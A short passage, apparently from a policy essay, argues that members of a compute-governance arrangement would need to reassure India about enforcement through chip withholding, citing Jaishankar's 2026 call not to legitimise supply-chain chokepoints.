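Members would also have to reassure India about enforcement, because their strongest tool is to withhold chips. Jaishankar told the September meeting of Global South countries that they must "not accept or legitimise" chokepoints in supply chains, finance or connectivity, according to The New Indian Express's *'Global South in front row of global crisis, back row of decision-making'* (2026). He spoke amid a conflict in West Asia and concern about energy supplies, but his objection applies just as well to GPUs.
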